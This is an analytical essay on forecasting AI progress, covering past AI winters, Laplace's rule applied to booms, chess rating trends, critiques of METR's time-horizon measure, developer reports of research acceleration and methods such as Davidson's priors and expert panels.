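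In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that the disappointments recur because researchers keep underestimating how complicated intelligence is. They treat success at a narrow task as a step towards general intelligence, although the remaining steps may be of a completely different kind. They forget that things people find easy, such as walking through a crowd, can be very hard for machines. They give programs and tests names like "reading comprehension", which encourage everyone to think a machine has the human ability of that name. They also assume that intelligence can be separated from the body and its needs.

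Mitchell's argument gives a reason to group today's AI with past booms even though the technology has changed. Early programs lacked computing power and expert systems lacked flexibility, while today's models learn from enormous amounts of data. But if past disappointments shared a cause in people's poor understanding of intelligence, these differences may not prevent another one.

### What two busts can tell us

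Laplace's rule of succession turns a short record like this into a probability. Suppose that every boom has the same unknown chance p of ending in a bust, and that all values of p from 0 to 1 initially seem equally likely. The chance of seeing two busts in two booms is p². Once we have seen them, the probability density for p is 3p², where the 3 makes the total probability equal one. The chance that the next boom ends in a bust is the average value of p:

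∫₀¹ p × 3p² dp = 3/4

In general, after k busts in n booms, the rule gives (k + 1)/(n + 2). With two busts in two booms, the probability that p lies below x is x³, so the 95% range runs from the cube root of 0.025 to the cube root of 0.975, or from 0.29 to 0.99. The record is therefore compatible with busts following fewer than a third of booms or nearly all of them. Much of the 3/4 also comes from the starting assumption, since the rule gives 1/2 before any booms are observed.

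The answer depends heavily on what counts as a boom and what counts as a bust.

| Cases counted | Busts | Chance for the next case | 95% range for p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The two standard booms | 2 of 2 | 75% | 29% to 99% |
| Six separate disappointments | 6 of 6 | 88% | 59% to over 99% |
| The two standard booms, plus deep learning from 2012 to 2022 | 2 of 3 | 60% | 19% to 93% |
| The two standard booms, if only a halt in chess progress counts as a bust | 0 of 2 | 25% | 1% to 71% |

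The six disappointments are machine translation, early neural networks, speech recognition at DARPA, AI in Britain, expert systems and the Fifth Generation project. Any such list will contain only cases that ended badly, because people remember these projects for having failed. Machine learning grew through the 1990s and 2000s without a comparable collapse, but hardly anyone lists that growth as a boom.

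The two standard busts are also not fully independent. DARPA was a major funder before both, and both booms relied mainly on programs with hand-written rules. If the two outcomes had a correlation of 0.5, they would count as 1.33 independent cases, and the rule would give 70% instead of 75%. The change is small because two cases contain little information even if they are independent.

Applying Laplace's rule to booms also doesn't show when the next bust will come. From 1956 to 2026 there were about 51 years outside the two winters, and a winter began in two of them. Applying the rule to years instead gives a chance of about 16% that another winter begins within three years. A forecaster can therefore consistently believe that a bust is likely eventually but unlikely in the next three years.

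### Did the winters stop progress?

Chess provides the best long record of capability through both winters. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades. A player rated 200 Elo points above an opponent should score about 76% against them. Progress was smooth on a scale of years from the 1960s until about 2008.

Grace reports one estimate that chess programs have gained about 40 Elo points a year since 1960. At that rate, they would have gained 240 points over the six years of the first winter, enough for a program from the end of that period to score 80% against one from the start. Yearly ratings are available for the second winter, and they rose fairly steadily by about 50 points a year. Over thirteen years, that adds up to 650 points, enough for the newer program to score about 98%. AI Impacts' *Historic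 trends in chess AI* records that IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997, when AI was supposedly still in its second winter.

The chess data in Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* show only one conspicuous flat stretch. It followed a large jump in 2008, outside both AI winters, and progress later resumed. The top rating on a Swedish list rose from 3529 in 2019 to 3558 in 2020.

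Other fields that Grace examined also improved through much of the second winter. Go programs gained about one handicap stone a year for three decades, although unevenly. In contests against strong young human players, the handicap that programs needed fell by four stones in one year and did not change over three other years.

These results can't show that funding cuts do no harm, because chess had other sources of money. Lighthill noted that computer manufacturers had invested heavily in chess programs to advertise their machines. Hardware accounted for roughly half of the improvement in chess, and it kept getting cheaper regardless of government support for AI. Grace also warned that easily measured abilities may improve faster than others, and that people are more likely to study problems where progress has been fast.

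The number of people working on AI did not fall in the first winter either. The historian Thomas Haigh found that membership of the main American professional group for AI nearly tripled, from 1,241 when Lighthill's survey appeared to 3,500 by mid-1978. Membership is a weak sign of active research, but a collapsing field would be unlikely to attract so many new members.

Agencies cut funding for machine translation after its output on general text had remained poor for ten years, so the cuts didn't cause the stall in progress. Sceptics who expect a new winter because they see signs of stagnation therefore need evidence that progress is stagnating now, and earlier winters aren't evidence of that.

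### Four meanings of "overhyped"

People who call AI overhyped may mean that AI companies are overvalued or that their products are less useful than advertised. They may also mean that progress is slower, or human-level AI further away, than enthusiasts claim. These claims need different evidence, and some can be true while others are false.

The price of a company depends on its future profits. In October 2025, investors valued OpenAI at about 25 times the annualised revenue it reached by the end of the year. Whether that was too much depends on how quickly its revenue grows, what it costs to run the models and whether competitors force prices down. The makers of Lisp machines failed because ordinary computers improved so much. Similarly, an AI company could lose most of its value because rivals offered equally good models more cheaply, which would be a sign of rapid progress.

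To judge whether AI is useful now, we need to compare it with the best alternative on a real job, including all the costs. For example, ALPAC compared the accuracy, speed and cost of machine translation with those of human translators, who were plentiful. About 500 were registered with the government as looking for work. Lighthill similarly compared AI with conventional engineering, and cited an automatic landing system that used no AI and performed better than human pilots. Such findings go out of date quickly when the technology is improving, so a poor result today is weak evidence about next year's products.

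Claims about the pace of progress need repeated measurements on a stable scale, and the choice of unit affects how those measurements should be read. Grace found in 2013 that gains in percentage accuracy had diminished steeply on many machine-learning tasks. She noted that one more percentage point may be worth much more to users at 90% accuracy than at 30%, so the shrinking gains did not necessarily show that the field was stalling, as a sceptic might have concluded. She also found that progress on some vision tasks had recently sped up. By 2017, AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* warned readers that her findings did not cover the faster progress in machine learning since 2013.

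The history of booms is most relevant to predictions of when capabilities will arrive. The scientists who told Lighthill to expect all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s were badly wrong. Lighthill reported a general view that broad, self-organising systems were unrealistic in the twentieth century, and that proved correct. He did worse on narrow tasks. He thought handwriting recognition was completely out of reach, but by the late 1990s banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques. ALPAC was right that useful machine translation was not imminent. Victor Yngve of MIT told the committee that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible, but that nobody knew when the necessary knowledge would arrive.

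Early sceptics were much better than enthusiasts at predicting the following two or three decades. But someone who answered "not soon" every year would have matched their record, and you can't tell from that rule when it will stop working.

### Two recent claims of a slowdown

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, and it had driven most of the progress since GPT-2. Many commentators concluded that AI progress as a whole was stalling.

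About six weeks after the report on Orion, OpenAI announced o3, which by its own figures raised the best score on FrontierMath from about 2% to 25.2%. On METR's tasks, o3's time horizon was more than twice that of o1, released four months earlier. The broad claim was wrong, but the narrower claim about pretraining may well have been right. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, models without reasoning have improved less than half as fast as the frontier has since reasoning models appeared. Sutskever had correctly described a problem with one method, but people who treated that as a forecast for the whole field missed the method that was replacing it.

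The second claim followed the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, called it overhyped and underwhelming, and Cal Newport asked in the New Yorker what would happen if AI didn't get much better. Many users had expected a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

On METR's original tasks, GPT-5's horizon was about 46% longer than that of o3, released less than four months earlier. That is one doubling every 208 days, almost exactly the long-run trend. GPT-5 disappointed people partly because, although its horizon was about 25 times that of GPT-4, they had already seen much of that gain in o1 and o3. In November, Claude Opus 4.5 reached a horizon more than twice as long as GPT-5's, and METR's main estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 was higher still.

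METR's data could not have established a slowdown within weeks of GPT-5's release. If the errors in two models' estimated time horizons are independent, and each is within a factor of two in 95% of cases, the ratio between the horizons is uncertain by about 1.4 doublings either way. At seven months per doubling, it would take about ten months of normal growth to be confident that the newer model was better at all. The errors are partly shared, so less time is needed, but one release can still rarely confirm or refute a trend.

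Two false alarms also give enthusiasts little basis for dismissing the next claim of hype, just as two failed booms are a poor basis for predicting a third. The false alarms aren't independent, because much of the progress that refuted both came from reasoning models. When that source of improvement runs out, a similar claim could turn out to be correct.

### The sceptics' best reply

Sceptics can also use the chess record. Computers' chess ratings rose steadily for four decades, through both winters, and computers eventually beat the best human player. The broad intelligence that early researchers had hoped chess would lead to did not follow. An analyst extending the trend in 1972 could have predicted superhuman chess reasonably well without learning anything about when a computer would be able to hold a conversation. Similarly, steady growth in time horizons may accurately measure improvement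 at tasks like METR's without bringing AI much closer to doing everything a human worker does.

This is a serious objection to claims about arrival dates, and several more years of rising scores on similar tests would not answer it. The objection is weaker than it was in the 1970s, because modern systems are much more general. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas a modern language model can write software, solve mathematics problems and translate Russian without anyone having written separate rules for each. Lighthill criticised the field mainly for failing to produce programs this general, so his criticism doesn't apply directly to language models. But most of the rapid recent progress is in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, and a sceptic can reasonably ask for evidence of similar progress in other fields.

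Falling hardware prices helped chess programs keep improving through the winters, but AI developers now depend much more on rising budgets. On Epoch AI's figures, if budgets stopped growing, better chips alone would double training compute about every 21 months instead of every five. The slower rate is almost exactly what Sevilla and colleagues found for the decades before 2010. A cut in spending would slow growth further.

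A crash in the value of AI companies could therefore slow progress, though probably not stop it, even if the technology had no fundamental problem. Developers would keep the chips they had already bought, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that better algorithms and data reduce the training compute needed for a given capability several-fold each year. But finding and testing those improvements takes a lot of compute, so a long fall in spending would probably slow them too.

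## Do trends in test results carry over to real work?

A trend can be real and last for decades, as the one in chess ratings did, without measuring what a forecast is about. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss this in *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), their book arguing against building such AI. They accept that extending a steady line by a year or two often works, but say that forecasters usually want to know what will happen when the line reaches a certain height, which nobody knows. Their example is perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text. Perplexity follows a steady line on a graph, but nobody could calculate in advance what perplexity a model needs to play chess well, so developers have to run the model to find out.

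*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that benchmark scores can rank models without showing how much better one is than another. Most benchmarks have this problem. METR's time horizon seems to avoid it by measuring in hours of human work, a unit everyone understands. But that depends on whether an hour of work on METR's chart is equivalent to an hour of work in an office.

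### Is human time a measure of difficulty?

In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis praised METR's tasks and the caution of its technical paper, but called the graph's vertical axis, which shows how long tasks take people, arbitrary. They argued that this time depends on many things that have little to do with how hard a task is for a machine. Counting the words in a passage, for example, takes longer if the passage is longer. They suggested that someone could assemble one set of word-counting and question-answering tasks that take people 30 seconds on average, and another set that take 20 minutes, with GPT-4 getting half right on each. They also asked where songwriting would go on the chart, since Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon and Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" on and off for half a decade.

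The difference between 30 seconds and 20 minutes is 40-fold, or 5.3 doublings, about three years of progress at seven months per doubling. METR's revisions suggest that the choice of tasks makes a smaller difference within one kind of work. When METR enlarged its task suite, the estimated time horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and GPT-5's rose by 55%.

Marcus and Davis's 40-fold example is realistic for comparisons between kinds of work, though, since METR found much shorter horizons for visual computer tasks. In METR's note on the method's limits, a main contributor to the 2025 study gives a more extreme case, estimating Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. He also mentions a puzzling result from SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs. A job's price should roughly reflect the hours it takes,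 but OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's success rate.

Marcus and Davis are right that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do whatever a person can do in two hours. But they go too far in concluding that the chart can't support any predictions, because the pace of improvement on a fixed kind of task doesn't depend on where the scale starts. In its note, METR mainly defends that pace rather than any one model's horizon. Forecasting when a real job will be automated, though, also requires knowing how METR's hours convert into that job's hours.

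### What a 50% success rate leaves out

In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, to its chart. Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that the chart doesn't address reliability, which he considers the key problem with generative AI.

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, almost 11 times shorter. If METR's fitted curve held at higher success rates, the 95% horizon would be roughly two minutes, about 150 times shorter than the 50% horizon.

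METR's data aren't enough to check that two-minute figure. The curve has only two parameters, so the 80% horizon isn't fully independent of the 50% one, and better results on very long tasks can lower the 80% horizon. According to METR's note, measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, which is more than METR's entire suite. The tasks would also have to be almost free of mistakes, because if 2% were broken, every model would have a 99% horizon of zero.

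The note concedes much of Marcus's point. People can't hand over every task shorter than a model's horizon, because some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the work AI can take over. A better model may need help half as often, but its remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take people longer to fix.

If the curve relating success rate to task length keeps its shape as models improve, requiring a higher success rate delays the forecast without changing the growth rate. An 11-fold difference between the 50% and 80% horizons is 3.4 doublings, or a little over a year at the 129-day doubling time measured since 2023. But the two horizons don't always move together. Claude Opus 4.5 set a record at 50%, while its 80% horizon was about the same as those of older models.

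### Realistic tasks and reliable timings

Nathan Witkin makes a broader criticism in *Against the METR graph*. He starts with five differences that METR itself had listed between test tasks and real ones. In the tests, a program marks every answer, and the models don't have to work with or compete against anyone else. Few test tasks require them to use a limited resource efficiently, few punish a single mistake, and the environment usually changes only when the model acts.

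METR had also rated its tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness". No model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin thinks METR should have made this its main result. However, Kwa and colleagues found that although models scored lower on the messier tasks, their success rate had risen about as fast as on the tidier ones.

Even the messier tasks had answers that a program could mark. According to METR's note, developers can use any automatically marked task for reinforcement learning, so models get a lot of practice at them. To stop a test from overstating performance at work, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the developers use for training, with far less money than the developers have.

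Witkin also criticises the human timings. METR recruited 140 engineers, mainly through its employees' professional networks. The 97 tasks that make up most of the chart's longer range had 286 successful human attempts, or about three each. METR also paid by the hour, which rewards slow work.

The small number of attempts per task matters less than it seems. Suppose individual times typically vary by a factor of 2.3. The average of three attempts at one task could easily be wrong by a factor of 1.6, but if the errors are independent, averaging over all 286 attempts reduces the error to about 5%. An error shared by all the attempts doesn't shrink, but it leaves the doubling time unchanged. ErnestScribbler found that counting failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. METR leaves them out because people often failed for irrelevant reasons.

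Bonuses partly offset the incentive to work slowly. The fastest successful person on a task earned a bonus equal to their hourly rate times the average time everyone spent on it. With three people per task, each had on average a one in three chance of winning, so the expected bonus was about a third of the pay for an average attempt. Someone could earn roughly as much extra by taking a third longer. Working slowly could inflate the timings somewhat, but it would affect the trend only if people stretched long tasks proportionally more than short ones.

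Witkin's concern about leaked answers is more serious for the trend. Of the 35 task families he could identify, 11 had public solutions and another 10 contained public tasks. If newer models have seen more of this material in training, they will appear to have improved faster than they have.

Lee's complaint about realism is harder to answer than his complaint about sample size. If METR hired a thousand more engineers, it could time its tasks very accurately, but the tasks still wouldn't resemble most jobs. Lee notes that in many workplaces, goals change partway through a project, and people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was any good.

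### Testing judgement

METR has begun to test work of this kind. On 20 November 2026 it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), an update with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

Results were much weaker on two tasks that required judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, and the models graded arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

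The models had still improved. A year earlier METR had rated their designs "clearly below the bar", but it rated designs by newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Both findings can be right only if a design can barely meet METR's standard without being useful to its staff. Nobody can calculate a doubling time from these two ratings, because they show only which designs are better, not by how much. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

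METR has also tried using money instead of human time as its measure. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which people and an AI model achieve the same improvement. The AI is better value than people below that budget and worse value above it. METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each further 1% reduction took people about 16 hours, or $2,500 at $150 an hour.

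Six models then worked on the problem with up to $10,000 each. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 achieved nothing that held up under checking, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, enough to pay for 22 hours of human work, though METR considers the human cost very uncertain. The models gained little even though a computer can easily measure the result of a speedrun, so automatic checking doesn't guarantee that AI will do well. People spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work, and that kind of search may be hard for AI too.

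Other evidence suggests that measured time horizons can also understate what AI agents can do. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a METR researcher, describes agents writing a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take one person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but far beyond what the agents' measured horizons implied. The instructions were very precise, which probably made these projects more manageable than many shorter ones. A horizon measured on one kind of task can therefore be too high or too low for another, depending partly on how precisely someone can specify the work.

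### What developers found in their own work

AI developers can observe real use directly. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that it had an "automated research intern", a system able to carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* reported that between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work that would take four to eight hours.

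The announcement and the figures are compatible, because a system can complete some tasks that take days while failing most tasks that take half a day. Success also depended heavily on the type of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing code for running finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives success rates for broader categories from August to October, which were 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

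An agent with a low success rate may still save its user time, even if it needs help. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's staff to keep the best agents for three months. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers 2 to 4 hours* (2026) adds that the time agents spent running had grown elevenfold, to 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. But the survey asked about a hypothetical trade, and running time measures activity rather than results.

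OpenAI's models have improved far more slowly than that. On the company's own index of benchmark results, they have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI measured a gain of 14 points a year for the whole frontier since late 2024. The two indexes use different benchmarks, so the small difference may not be real.

There is stronger evidence of an effect at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's progress had recently sped up 1.9-fold, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and judges that help from AI probably explained most of the speed-up. If so, test performance is already turning into faster research. But METR measured the improvement on clearly defined tasks, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. No controlled experiment separated the effect of AI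 from that of higher spending.

### Naam's comparison

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the developers' data contradict the forecasts. In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), he estimates that agents at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes. For Google, which published a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model, he puts the figure at about nine minutes. By his calculation, estimates based on tests are about 8.8 hours for OpenAI, 33 times as long, and about 6.2 hours for Google, 41 times as long.

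Naam extrapolates those longer figures from a rule of thumb that the 80% time horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The longest 80% horizon he cites from METR's chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. Compared with that, the gaps are about 15-fold and 27-fold. This comparison is also inexact, because OpenAI and Google were using other models, some of them probably newer.

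Part of the gap may also come from how people estimate task lengths. METR times skilled programmers who are new to the problem, and Naam notes that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI and Google based their estimates on their own specialists, a task they recorded as 16 minutes might take well over two hours on METR's scale. A full tenfold difference would reduce Naam's gaps to about threefold and fourfold. Most of the original gap would then come from how task length is measured, though agents would be no better at the developers' work.

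Naam raises OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the tools that agents use. He finds that uncertainty about this adjustment doesn't change his conclusions much. However, an 80% horizon is very sensitive to such problems. If 10% of requests are impossible, an agent has to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are impossible, no agent can reach 80% at any task length.

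### A delay or a slower trend?

If real work always lags behind tests by the same factor, forecasters only have to move their dates later. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, or 18 months at METR's latest pace, and a 41-fold gap adds about another month. Naam recognises that exponential growth would soon close gaps of this size, so his more important claim is that the gap is growing. He reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the test trend predicted. On that trend, the horizon would have doubled only slightly more than once in those four months, so Naam's claim depends on whether roughly one doubling didn't happen. Google's chart covers a single period, so it can't show whether the gap is growing.

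OpenAI's figures for March and October allow a rough check over a longer period. The table uses task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of the two task groups' ranges, and a curve of the type METR uses, drawn through each month's two success rates.

| Success rate | Requests assumed impossible | March | October | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | none | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5.0 months |
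| 50% | 10% | 60 minutes | 3.0 hours | 4.4 months |
| 80% | none | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 80% | 10% | 15 minutes | 26 minutes | 9 months |

At 50% success, the horizon at work grew almost as fast as METR's. At 80% it grew much more slowly, which supports Naam. But the doubling time at 80% halves if a tenth of requests are assumed to have been impossible. The 80% figures are also much less certain, because they extend a curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of several minutes, and two success rates per month are too few to check the curve's shape.

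Agents completed a larger share of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October (35%) than of two-to-four-hour tasks in March (23%). The length of work they could handle at that modest level of reliability had therefore more than doubled in seven months, and this comparison doesn't depend on fitting a curve.

All of these comparisons assume that researchers kept delegating similar work. If people give better agents harder tasks, success rates can stay flat while ability improves. This may have happened, since OpenAI reported in September that agents were handling increasingly complex tasks. Suppose half the delegated tasks are monitoring training runs, with a 79% success rate, and half are writing code for running models, with a 25% success rate. The overall success rate is 52%. If monitoring falls to a quarter of the tasks, the overall rate drops to 39%, even though the agents are no worse.

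The mix could also have shifted toward tasks that suit agents better. OpenAI warns that some of the improvement since March may come from researchers choosing such tasks. If the two success rates stayed the same, raising monitoring's share of the work from zero to 39% would lift overall success from 25% to 46%, an increase about as large as the whole reported gain on two-to-four-hour tasks. Researchers probably also avoid giving agents work they expect them to fail at. If so, the success rate across all the researchers' work would be lower than the published one.

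The forecast depends far more on the growth rate than on the present size of the gap. Starting from 16 minutes, an 80% horizon would have to double 9.3 times to reach a working month. It would get there in mid-2029 if it doubled every 3.6 months, and in 2041 if it doubled every 19 months. OpenAI could narrow this range by giving its newest agents a sample of the tasks that researchers delegated in March, which would keep the mix of work the same.

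## How do forecasters weigh the trend against other evidence?

When a trend gives dates as far apart as 2029 and 2041, forecasters have to decide how much to rely on it. Some start from the decades in which nobody built human-level AI, some model the causes of progress, and others ask a panel. They all draw on much of the same history, but their dates differ by decades.

### Starting from 70 years without success

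In 2021 Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published *Semi-informative Priors over AI Timelines*. He imagined someone isolated since 1956, when AI research began. This person has learned only how much effort goes into AI each year and that nobody has yet built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any mental task as well and as cheaply as a person.

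In the simplest version, each year is one attempt, and every attempt has the same unknown chance of success. The forecaster chooses f, the chance that seemed reasonable for the first year. After n failures, the chance of success in the next year is

1 / (n + 1/f)

and the chance of success within the next s years is

s / (n + 1/f + s − 1)

Laplace's rule would have given researchers an even chance of building AGI in their first year. Davidson considered a first-year chance between 1/1,000 and 1/100 more reasonable, and often used 1/300. After 64 years without success by the end of 2020, that gives a probability of 16/379, or about 4%, for AGI by 2036. His overall estimate was 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%, mainly because research effort and computation have grown so quickly that a recent year should count as more than one early year. For AGI by 2100, he gave 20%, with a range from 5% to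 35%.

The choice of f affects the forecast far more than the record of failure does. Seventy failures lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/370. For the ten years from 2026, the formula gives 0.9% if f is 1/1,000, 2.6% if it is 1/300, and 5.6% if it is 1/100.

Davidson deliberately left out evidence of progress, so the failure to build AGI in 1966 counts as much as the failure in 2025, when AI could already write software. His prior is therefore a starting point for forecasters to update with other evidence. To raise the probability of AGI within ten years from 2.6% to 50%, they need evidence that is 37 times as likely if AGI arrives in that time as if it doesn't.

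### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

Forecasters who fit trends use the evidence Davidson left out. Epoch AI, for example, chose between curves by how well they predicted later scores. But this works only for abilities that are already measurable.

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, accepts that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI can already do at least minimally. He argues that for tasks AI can't do at all, extrapolation leads people to imagine a better version of current AI. His example is a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and couldn't do. The table doesn't mention programming, mathematics, image generation or answering questions, all of which had become prominent uses of AI by 2025.

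Erdil makes the same objection to an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. Acemoglu started from the 20% of work exposed to language models, assumed that about 23% of it would be worth automating, and multiplied by the savings. Erdil thinks this is reasonable for a technology that amounts to better language models, but he expects most of the gains to come from work that current models can't do.

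Erdil prefers to start from the human brain. He estimates that developers already have as much computation and data as a brain uses to learn most tasks, so the missing piece is a good enough learning algorithm. He thinks finding one will take more computation than the field has already used, perhaps 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ operations, but no more than 10⁴⁵, an upper limit based on evolution. If every power of ten in that range is equally likely, and total computation grows a thousandfold by 2030, the chance of finding the algorithm by then is 3/19 to 3/15, or 16% to 20%. He halves this to about 10% to allow for errors in the model, but says the true figure should be higher because developers can compensate for a worse algorithm with more computation.

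This result depends largely on the upper limit. If the limit were 10³⁵, the same calculation would give 33% to 60% before halving. Erdil has good reason to say that a flat line at zero doesn't show that a task is decades away, but his alternative gives only a very rough date.

### Modelling the causes of progress

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, uses a causal model. The model calculates how fast inputs such as computation and research labour improve AI, then has the improved AI speed up the research. Progress can therefore slow when an input runs short or accelerate when AI takes over more of the work, neither of which a straight line can show. But the modellers have to choose values for quantities that nobody has measured well.

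One of these is how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes d times as long as its predecessor, N doublings take

T(1 − d^N) / (1 − d)

months. METR's note on the limits of its method points out that this parameter alone can move the project's date for an automated coder between 2028 and 2050. One of the model's builders replied that it could move the date even later, because the model also allows doublings to get harder. With his own settings, a constant doubling time gave 2035.

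A simpler calculation shows why the effect is so large. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was about 16 doublings short of the 125-year tasks that the project associates with automated coding. The calculation assumes that the first of those doublings takes four months.

| Each doubling takes | Time for 16 doublings | Date reached |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% less time than the last | 2.7 years | August 2028 |
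| 5% less | 3.7 years | August 2029 |
| the same | 5.3 years | March 2031 |
| 5% more | 7.9 years | October 2033 |
| 10% more | 12 years | November 2037 |

After a year, the horizon would have doubled 3.4 times in the first row, 3.0 times in the middle row and about 2.8 times in the last. METR can measure a single model's horizon only to within about a factor of two, so a year of data would barely distinguish between scenarios that end nine years apart.

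One argument for expecting doublings to get easier eventually is that an AI that could do everything people can do would have an infinite time horizon. To get there, the horizon would at some point have to grow faster than any exponential. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. But this argument doesn't establish when doublings would start to get easier, or by how much.

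### Asking a panel

Panel members can consider trends, causal models and evidence that trend curves leave out, such as the booms that ended in AI winters. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026 and published the results as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median forecast was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The survey's definition of AGI requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

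The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying the two medians gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050, so without that assumption the median would be later than 2050. (Medians from different people don't multiply exactly.)

A panel's answer is hard to check because nobody can see how its members weighed the evidence. Forecasters in the institute's 2022 tournament underestimated progress on benchmarks, but this is only a weak reason to suspect that the panel's dates are too late, since short-run accuracy in the tournament had little relation to long-run views. The panel is also not independent of the trend, because its members see the same charts.

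### How much should one new measurement count?

Forecasters often announce new dates after a single new model. Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how large such a change should be. Suppose a forecaster thinks the time horizon is equally likely to be doubling every four months or every seven. After six months, the faster trend implies 1.5 doublings and the slower one 0.86, a difference of 0.64. A new model released at that point falls exactly on the four-month trend. Individual models vary around the true trend with a standard deviation of one doubling, which covers both measurement error and the chance that a model is unusually good or bad for its date. If these errors are normally distributed, the forecaster's probability for the four-month trend should rise from 50% to about 55%.

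The result is about 1.2 times (e^(0.64²/2)) as likely under the faster trend as under the slower one, so the forecaster should raise the probability of the faster trend from 50% to 55%.

Waiting makes it much easier to tell the two trends apart, because the gap between them keeps growing. A result on the four-month trend would favour that trend by 2.3 to 1 after a year and by 27 to 1 after two years. Halving the error has the same effect as doubling the wait. Testing more models on the same tasks after six months would help much less, because their results share much of the same error.

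### METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic

In November 2026, many forecasters changed their dates by far more than this after a report from METR. Its staff had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewing about 15 people. They concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

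The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which METR found a speed-up of 1.9. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026), a summary of the report, METR's alternative analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Adding models from every developer lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggested that this gap arose either because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' ability or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

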